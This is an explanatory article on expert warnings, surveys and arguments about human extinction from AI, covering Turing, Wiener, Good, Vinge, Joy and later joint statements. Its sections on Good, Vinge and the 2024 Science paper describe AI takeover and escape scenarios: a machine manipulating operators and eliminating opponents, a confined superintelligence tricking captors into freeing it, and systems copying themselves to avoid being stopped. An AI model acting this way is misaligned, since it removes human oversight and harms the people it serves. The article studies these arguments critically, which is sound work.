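# Expert warnings and surveys about human extinction from AI, and the arguments behind them

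## What counts as a warning, a survey and a systematic argument

Since 1951 scientists and writers have warned that machines might take control from humanity or destroy it. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) have since joined them, and since 2012 researchers have surveyed AI specialists about how likely this is. Others have written essays, books, numbered arguments and mathematical theorems on the question. These texts differ greatly in what they predict and how much support they offer for it. A one-sentence post on social media and a long book can both end with the claim that AI may kill everyone, so a reader needs a few terms to work out what each adds.

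### The outcomes and the numbers

Extinction here means the death of all humans. A war or an epidemic that killed nine people in ten would not be extinction, because hundreds of millions of people would survive and could rebuild. Disempowerment means a permanent state in which humanity can no longer determine its own future. Extinction is one form of disempowerment, but humans could also live on under AI systems that make every important decision. Chimpanzees are in roughly that position today, because they survive where humans leave forest standing and can't influence where that is.

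Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent global dictatorship run by humans rather than machines might qualify. Philosophers disagree about exactly what the concept covers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves examines four broad approaches to defining it, the first of which uses human extinction alone. The choice of definition matters for AI in particular because if people lived comfortably forever under machines that ran everything, humanity would have lost control, but it is much less clear that it would have lost its prospects.

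A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Many people give a number without defining "doom" or saying by when it would happen. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

Two p(doom) figures of around 10 percent can refer to different events and different periods. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years. Hubinger's estimate is for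 the death of everyone, while Ord's also covers futures in which people survive. Ord's period is also ten times as long. If the risk were the same in every decade, a 10 percent risk per decade would leave a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of getting through a century, so Hubinger's figure would grow to about 65 percent over Ord's period. Ord's figure, spread out in the same way, would shrink to about 1 percent per decade. A constant rate is unrealistic, since the danger might fall almost entirely in the years when the most powerful systems first appear, but the calculation gives a sense of how much the difference in periods matters.

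The same person can also give different estimates for different dates. A reader commenting on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) described people who doubt that current language models will lead to human-level AI but expect such AI to be hard to control once it arrives. They could consistently give a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100. An unstated condition can also change the answer. Someone who thinks that a certain kind of AI would bring catastrophe with probability 50 percent, and that it has a 40 percent chance of being built, could report 50 percent or 20 percent, depending on whether they took the question to assume that it is built.

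Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent. In an interview that Scribner quotes, Hinton said of people who offer such estimates, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." A gut feeling from someone who knows the subject can still be informative, but it is not a measurement, even when expressed as a percentage.

### The vocabulary of the danger

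Most of the warnings concern AI more capable than the people who make it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Misaligned AI pursues goals that its designers did not intend, though it need not be malicious. For example, a system is misaligned if a company trains it to earn high ratings from customers, hoping it will help them, and it learns to flatter them instead. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which an AI does what its user wants but the user wants to do harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Warnings about extinction draw on both dangers, so it often helps to check which one an author means.

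Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes could both benefit from more computing power, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off. Many writers defend the claim at length in books and essays and use it to explain why an AI with no interest in harming anyone might still come into conflict with humanity.

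### Believing a person and believing an argument

Testimony and argument are two different ways to persuade someone that AI may cause human extinction. Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which a hearer accepts a claim on a speaker's word, for example because the speaker knows the field. Someone who gives an argument instead offers premises as true and a conclusion that follows from them, and the argument's merits do not depend on who puts it forward.

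Most people learned almost everything they know about history or medicine from testimony, that is, from what others told them. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to accept testimony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main positions. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Otherwise, they argue, it would be reasonable to believe any anonymous blogger one had no cause to doubt. Non-reductionists reply that this standard is too strict, since a traveler can surely believe a stranger's directions to the hotel. In their view, hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have good reason to think the speaker is wrong.

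The dispute matters less when an expert makes a surprising claim, because both sides then agree that facts about the speaker count. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) illustrates this with a person who sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears somebody describe the make and color of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it after opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

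Employees of the leading AI companies work with models that the public has not yet used. VandeHei and Allen give this as a reason to take the employees' fears seriously, although they call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" in the same article. These employees have direct knowledge of how current systems behave and of whether anyone has a reliable method for controlling stronger ones. But a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments would respond, how far a weapon could spread and what goals future machines will have, and skill in training neural networks is much less help in judging those.

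Deciding whom to believe is harder when experts contradict each other, as they do here. Scribner reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Goldman points out that a presumptive right to believe speakers doesn't help when experts disagree, because nobody can believe both sides. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts without becoming an expert: each side's arguments, whether other experts agree, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

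Two of the five, credentials and track record, do little to settle the matter for AI and extinction. People with excellent credentials disagree, and no one has a track record in predicting human extinction because it has never happened, although one can check whether a person's earlier forecasts of AI progress came true. Interests are easier to examine, but they conflict. VandeHei and Allen mention critics who say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favor them. But a company also has a motive to play down the dangers of its own product.

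Surveys provide evidence of how far specialists agree. The organizers put the same questions to many specialists and report the spread of answers, so readers don't hear only the loudest voices. They usually report a median (the middle answer) or a mean (the average), and the two can be far apart. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 90 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is about 21 percent. Surveys are also open to framing effects, in which different wordings of the same question get different answers. If one group estimates the chance that humanity survives and a similar group estimates the chance that it goes extinct, their average answers should add up to about 100 percent. If they add up to 120, the wording affected the answers. Even without framing effects, a survey result is still the combined testimony of many people. If a hundred respondents all took their opinion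 from the same book, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the book.

Some philosophers doubt that expert opinion deserves much weight in such matters. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and had argued in an earlier paper that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance. If that is right, it should apply especially to forecasts of an event that has never happened. It applies less to expert reports of what a system did in a test, which are much closer to observation than to forecasting. A layperson can therefore reasonably take an AI researcher's word for a good deal about AI systems. The same researcher's opinion on the probability of extinction is a reason to take the danger seriously and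 examine the arguments, but a poor reason to adopt the researcher's estimate.

### When an argument is valid and when it is sound

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion. Here is a small one:

1. Every lake in the park freezes in January.
2. Mirror Lake is in the park.

Therefore, Mirror Lake freezes in January.

The argument is valid, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. Validity depends only on how the statements are connected, so one can check it without knowing whether the premises are true. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. If another lake in the park lies over a hot spring and stays unfrozen all winter, the first premise is false and the argument is unsound, although it is still valid. Mirror Lake may well freeze anyway. Refuting a premise removes one reason to believe the conclusion, but it doesn't show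 that the conclusion is false.

Premises about the future of AI are rarely certain, so writers often attach probabilities to them. If a writer gives the first premise of a valid two-premise argument a probability of 0.8, and the second 0.9 assuming the first is true, they must give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It can be higher, because the conclusion might also come true in a way the argument leaves out.

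In practice, arguments also rely on testimony. An argument about AI may include the premise that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, which most readers will have to accept from specialists. Because the argument states this premise, readers know exactly which claim they are taking on trust and can ask other specialists about it.

### Four levels of support

Warnings and the texts behind them fall into four levels, according to how much reasoning they contain. The examples are invented.

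A bare statement is an assertion of danger with no reason given, for example, "Machines cleverer than we are could be the end of us, and I have started to lose sleep over it." Readers can judge it only by how far they trust the speaker.

A warning with stated reasons names one or more causes of danger but does not connect or defend them. An example is "AI could wipe us out, because the companies are racing each other and nobody knows how to control something smarter than its makers." A reader can disagree with these reasons, but the warning doesn't explain how a race between companies leads to everyone's death.

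An argued case connects its reasons in prose and defends them at length. In a long essay, for example, a writer might describe how competition has shortened the testing of new systems, then explain how a poorly tested system could acquire goals that nobody chose and why it might resist correction. The writer might then reply to readers who would simply switch the system off. The essay includes all the steps, but a critic may have to work out which ones the conclusion needs.

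An explicit argument spares the critic that work. Its author numbers the premises, defends each one and answers objections. The core might look like this:

1. Someone will build an AI system that would succeed in killing all humans if it tried.
2. If anyone builds such systems, at least one of them will try.

Therefore, an AI system will kill all humans.

This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most of the work in a real paper would be defending the two premises. Without that defense, the numbered lines would be little better than stated reasons. The term "systematic argument" covers both argued cases and explicit arguments.

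The levels describe the form of a text, not whether its claims are true, so a bare statement may be more accurate than an explicit argument. They also do not rank the speakers, since the same person can write a careful book and post a one-sentence warning.

### Three questions about one complaint

In 2024 a complaint appeared in the philosophical literature that warnings of extreme risk from AI had typically come without systematic arguments to support them. It can mean several things, and it helps to put them as separate questions:

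1. Did the warning itself give reasons?
2. Did a systematic argument for the same danger exist in print at the time?
3. Had critics tested that argument?

These questions can have different answers. Suppose a one-sentence petition with a thousand signatures gives no reasons. The complaint is then right on the first question. But if one of the signatories had published a book-length case for the same danger ten years earlier, the complaint is wrong on the second, at least for a reader willing to find the book. The answer to the third depends on whether anyone has tested the book's argument since, which takes more than praise or ridicule. Someone has to identify a particular premise or step and give a reason to reject it, so that others can judge whether the argument still holds.

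The second question includes the words "at the time" to exclude arguments made after the warning. A rigorous argument from 2022 may show that someone who gave a warning in 1960 was right to worry, but people in 1960 could not have used it to decide whether to listen.

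## Warnings by individual scientists and writers, 1951 to 2022

### Turing and Wiener

Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea that machines might take over to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to "hold the real supremacy over the world" and urged people to destroy them all. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion program. Turing supposed for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines, and thought it probable that the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

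In his talk, Turing predicted that people would lose power to machines, but he did not mention anyone being killed. He gave reasons for his prediction, but went straight from machines that outthink people to machines that rule them. Intelligence does not automatically bring power, as with a brilliant adviser who has no money, army or vote, and Turing did not explain how the machines would acquire power or why they would use it.

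Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal Science (Wiener, 1960). He began by disputing the common reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, so people can always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a checkers program. Its programmer supplied a list of factors, such as the value of pieces and their mobility, and the program adjusted the weight of each by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who knew how it learned but could not foresee how it would play.

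Wiener's main point was that when a machine handles data faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". To control a machine, a person needs time to notice what it is doing, work out whether that is what they wanted, and act. If the machine finishes first, even a working off switch is useless. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but send no signals about the body's position, so the patient falls over.

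Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines being smarter than people. He expected the human brain to remain better at the higher levels of reasoning for a long time. He also accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine had done, but this wouldn't help if they understood it only after the damage was done.

Wiener's second point was that machines, like magic in folk tales, do what they are told, even when that isn't what their owners want. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener applied the same point to nuclear war. Programmers would have to train a machine on war games, because enough real nuclear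 wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

Wiener gave no date or probability. He concluded only that if people use a machine too fast to interrupt, they had "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. He answered an objection and connected his reasons, so the article counts as an argued case, though a short one. Its argument is stronger for accidents than for extinction, because most of his examples involve limited losses, such as the factory owner's bankruptcy.

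Wiener supported his larger claim, that machines might come to dominate people, by comparing them to slaves. Masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he held that no slave can be completely both. He thought a clever Greek philosopher enslaved in Rome must often have controlled his less intelligent owner. This comparison is weaker than the argument about speed, because the philosopher had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, while a machine's designers have at least some control over its goals.

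### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the piece of reasoning that later warners borrowed most often. It takes up a few sentences of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper mostly about how such a machine might work. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any human in all intellectual activities.
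2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last thing people will ever have to invent, on one condition: it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

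The writer James Barrat calls this "a simple and elegant proof" in a Gizmodo excerpt from his book on AI. Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 needs an extra assumption about how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of redesigns fits into two years, and "explosion" is a fair word. But if every redesign is twice as hard as the last and takes twice as long, ten of them take 1,023 years. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the passage doesn't rule out the slow case. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close such gaps by rebuilding the argument with numbered premises.

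Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, even if it could. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

The only warning in Good's 1965 argument is the condition that the machine be docile, because steps 1 to 4 concern only how capable the machines become. The condition is odd because people are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, so it must already be cooperative before they have the method. Good did not say how likely that was. Quotations often leave out the condition, which makes the warning read as a celebration. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make".

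Good's paper was more hopeful than alarmed, and it opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind, writing in 1998 that "extinction" should probably replace "survival" in that sentence, because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines from taking over.

Other papers by Good, which lukeprog quotes, deal with the danger more directly. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In 1970 he responded to the suggestion that people could just cut the power. He said the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who were well paid and not worried about losing their jobs. It could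 then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Until late in the sequence, each step would look like ordinary advice. Between 1959 and 1970 Good published most of the argument that machines could cause human extinction, but he never put it together in one place.

His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. These errors are a reason to distrust his sense of timing, but they have no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion would follow once such a machine existed.

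### Vinge and Joy

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had described the intelligence explosion but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be proved wrong if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, because hardware might then level off long before it matched the brain, and the intelligence explosion would never start.

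He was more confident that nobody would stop it. He argued that the economic and military advantages of every advance in automation are so great that a country banning such advances only ensures that "someone else will get them first".

Vinge then considered whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up and use only its answers, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. He asked readers to imagine being the prisoner, with captors who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of planning would take about five minutes of the captors' time. Vinge argued that with so long to plan, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Captors who refused all advice would have no reason to build the machine. He thought building rules into its mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would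 favor machines without them.

Vinge gave reasons to expect loss of control but said much less about extinction itself. He called extinction "one possibility", thought it might not be the scariest, and supported it with analogies to how humans treat animals. In his argument about confinement, he also assumed, without defending the assumption, that the machine wants to get out.

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a far larger public with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long article in the magazine Wired. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) could make humans an endangered species. Unlike earlier weapons, all three can copy themselves, so a robot or an engineered microbe can spread out of control, while a bomb explodes only once. The three technologies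 also need no rare materials or large factories, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe.

That argument is Joy's own, and it applies best to germs. He relied heavily on other people for his case about intelligent machines. He took the timetable partly from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000. He also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, in which people hand over one decision after another to machines because machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

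The roboticist Hans Moravec described the most direct route to extinction. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would likewise displace biological humans, even without hostility, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He added that governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while, so the argument depends on what happens to those governments.

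Joy also cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent. Leslie had considered many dangers, so this is not a figure for AI. Joy wrote that in decades of designing software and processors he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. His standing as an engineer therefore supports his claims about unreliable software better than his claims about robot successors. The article still argues its case, and it ends by proposing what Joy called relinquishment, giving up certain lines of research as the United States had given up biological weapons.

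John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid answered Joy the same year. They recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts foresaw a small nuclear reactor in every home, pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse, and each side waited to tell the other, "I told you so." Their main objection was that Joy had projected the technology forward without accounting for how laws, markets and public protest change what people do with an invention. Joy could reply that societies need time to respond and that a self-copying technology might not allow it. The two sides disagreed about how fast institutions react, and few disagreements in this record are that definite.

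### Hawking, Musk and Gates

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published a warning in The Independent with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, coauthor of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Their short article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, was prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

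They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to Good, and lead to what Vinge called a "singularity". Such machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. The four wrote that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was studying the problem. They compared this to learning that aliens would arrive in a few decades and just promising to leave the lights on.

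The article gives reasons for its warning. Its point about physics shows that superhuman machines are possible, but not that anyone will build them soon, and it includes no argument that they would turn against people. It describes what might happen, gives no probability, and calls for research. Later that year Hawking told the BBC more bluntly that full AI could end the human race, because it would redesign itself at an increasing rate and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He was repeating Good's argument about an intelligence explosion and adding the point about evolution.

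In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reports. That October, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked him whether he planned to enter AI, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a notice by the Cambridge research center CSER, quotes his answer most fully. He guessed that humanity's "biggest existential threat" was probably AI. He favored some regulatory oversight and compared developers to a man in a story who is sure he can control the demon he summons.

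Musk's comparison expressed his worry that developers are overconfident, but he gave no reason in that answer to think that AI resembles a demon. In his August tweet, however, he also recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that argues the case at length. He repeated the warning for years, telling American state governors in 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization.

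In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2015, a user asked Bill Gates, the cofounder of Microsoft, how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but a few decades later their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Musk and some others and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Hutt (2016), in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, reports that he said the same in another session in 2016.

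Gates gave a rough timetable and expressed a concern that relied on Musk's, but he didn't explain what would go wrong. He never mentioned extinction, although the question gave him an opening to do so. A reader commenting on *Bill Gates problem of strong AI with conflicting goals*, an online discussion of an earlier remark, noticed that Gates had also aligned himself with Joy but did not want research to stop or slow down. Headlines that grouped Gates with Hawking and Musk obscured that difference.

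### The researchers who disagreed

A few days before Gates gave his answer, Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, Horvitz had set up a panel of AI researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed limits on genetic engineering in 1975.

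Horvitz and Selman wrote in their interim report of August 2009 that the panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel wanted researchers to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable, but the report does not give that explanation. It mentions the writings on the intelligence explosion without identifying a step in Good's reasoning that fails. Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly, which suggests that members had not agreed on exactly what they doubted. The panel also saw value in better methods for verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes, a concern similar to Wiener's.

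The panel's view deserved weight as expert opinion because its members were specialists who had met to discuss the question, whereas three of the four people who wrote the 2014 article were physicists. But the view was hardly better supported by argument than the warnings the panel rejected.

The second major dissent came in 2016 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running Stanford University project that Horvitz helped to start. A panel led by the computer scientist Peter Stone produced its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind because, it said, nobody had developed machines that could sustain long-term goals and intent by themselves, and nobody was likely to in the near future.

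The panel's point addresses a real premise of the takeover argument. A machine without long-term goals has little reason to gather power or resist correction, so if no machines with such goals are coming, neither is a takeover like the one Good imagined in 1970. But Good and Vinge were describing what would happen once someone built such machines, so one could accept everything the panel said about 2016 and still share their fears for a later date. The point also doesn't apply to Wiener's bottle factory, which could ruin its owner without having long-term goals. In these years, people often gave the same answer to whether the danger was near and whether it was real, although these are separate questions.

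### Who argued and who relied on others

Wiener, Vinge and Joy each published an argued case, and Good published the parts of one. Turing and the four scientists who wrote together in 2014 gave reasons but did not defend them. Musk and Gates gave essentially no reasons, though Wiener's and Vinge's arguments had been in print for decades by then, and Musk had pointed to a new book. The complaint that warnings lacked systematic arguments is therefore fair when applied to Musk's and Gates's remarks, but readers could have found such arguments elsewhere at the time.

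The number of famous names also overstates how much independent support there was. Gates cited Musk, and Musk recommended Bostrom. Hawking and his coauthors took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, whom Vinge had also quoted. If step 4 of Good's reasoning fails, several of these warnings lose their main support. Wiener's warning would be unaffected, because it concerns speed and badly chosen goals and doesn't require a self-improving machine.

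The warnings are weakest on how losing control of machines would lead to everyone's death. Turing did not address this step, Wiener described it only as a result of nuclear war, and Vinge gave it a few lines. Moravec's argument about robots outbidding people for land and energy comes closest to explaining why nobody would be left, though he thought taxes might postpone extinction for a long time.

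## Open letters and joint statements

Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the skeptical panel of 2009, both later signed warnings. In March 2023 Selman signed an open letter asking whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later Horvitz signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Signatories added only their names, so the two texts don't show whether either man had changed his mind, or why.

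### Six joint texts, 2015 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that Tegmark and others founded in 2014. In January 2015 it published a short letter recommending more research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a list of research topics attached. Hawking, Musk, Russell and thousands of others signed. The letter mentions potential pitfalls but not extinction. AI researchers could sign it easily because its recommendation was for more research.

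The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, governments were to impose the pause. The signatories argued that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, that its makers could not understand or reliably control it, and that the laboratories were racing each other. They did not use the word "extinction", but they asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

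A footnote in the pause letter lists twelve works in support of the claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". They include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible* and a long report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, but also a study of the labor market and a well-known critique of large language models. Some of the works contain systematic arguments that people could lose control of AI, but the footnote doesn't indicate which ones.

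The Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 people had signed by the day of its release, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) in the New York Times, and the number later passed 500, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not explain why AI might cause extinction.

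In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in Science in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues argue that companies are building systems that act and pursue goals by themselves, and that nobody knows how to make sure those goals are the intended ones. They warn that a system with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself to other computers so that nobody could stop it. They include human extinction among the possible results. They ask companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to be ready to halt dangerous systems.

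In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published another statement, the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. According to FLI's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. The statement mentions extinction only in its preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete.

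*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came from inside the industry. It is a statement of about 150 words by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
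2. Automated research might speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the systems it produces.
3. Society may therefore need a way to buy time.
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.
5. Nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

The employees therefore asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Step 2 is a cautious version of Good's intelligence explosion, and step 4 is close to what Vinge wrote about competition in 1993. The employees connected these reasons but did not defend them. For example, they called the danger in step 2 "a real risk" without saying how large it is or what it would lead to. They did not mention extinction, although a few employees of the same companies wrote bluntly about it in their own posts that September.

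| Text | Length | Signatories | Claim | Request | Reasons and works cited | Level of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, research letter (2015) | A few paragraphs | Thousands, including AI researchers, Hawking and Musk | AI offers great benefits and has potential pitfalls | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Steady progress in AI; attached list of research topics | Not a warning of extinction |
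| Future of Life Institute, pause letter (2023) | About 600 words | 27,565 by May 5, 2023: academics, executives, writers and others | AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity" | Pause training above GPT-4 for at least six months | Racing laboratories, systems nobody can reliably control; twelve works for the main claim | Stated reasons |
| Center for AI Safety, extinction statement (2023) | 22 words | Over 350 at release, later over 500: AI scientists, company heads, other experts | There is a risk of extinction from AI | Make reducing it a global priority | None | Bare statement |
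| Bengio and colleagues (Science, 2024) | Four pages | 25 authors, mostly academics | AI could cause extreme harm, including irreversible loss of control | More safety research, stronger government powers | Autonomous systems with unintended goals; research literature | Argued case, though brief |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement (2025) | 30 words and a preamble | Over 700 at launch, later over 50,000: scientists, politicians, clergy, celebrities, members of the public | Developing superintelligence now is too dangerous (implied) | Prohibit it until it is safe and the public agrees | List of concerns in the preamble | Bare statement |
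| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | About 150 words | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | Progress may outrun human understanding and control | Develop tools to slow AI development | Automated research and competition; no works | Stated reasons |

### Why joint texts lose their reasons

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the extinction statement has only 22 words because he wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He said he did not want to include a "menu of 30 potential interventions" because that dilutes the message.

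Adding claims to a joint statement can greatly reduce the number of people who sign it. Suppose an organizer sends 1,000 experts a draft with ten claims, each of which convinces 80 percent of them, and that accepting one claim makes nobody more likely to accept another. If people sign only what they fully believe, the draft will get about 107 signatures (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), while a draft with only one of the claims would get 800. In practice, people who accept one claim are often more likely to accept the others, so the loss would be smaller, but each added claim would still give some people a reason to refuse.

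People who agreed on very little else signed the extinction statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, had declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. *Statement on AI Risk* (Worley, 2023) notes that he did sign this one. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, although he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction. Schneier would not have signed if the statement had explained how AI would kill everyone, and either Yudkowsky or the company heads would probably not have signed if it had set out what to do about the risk.

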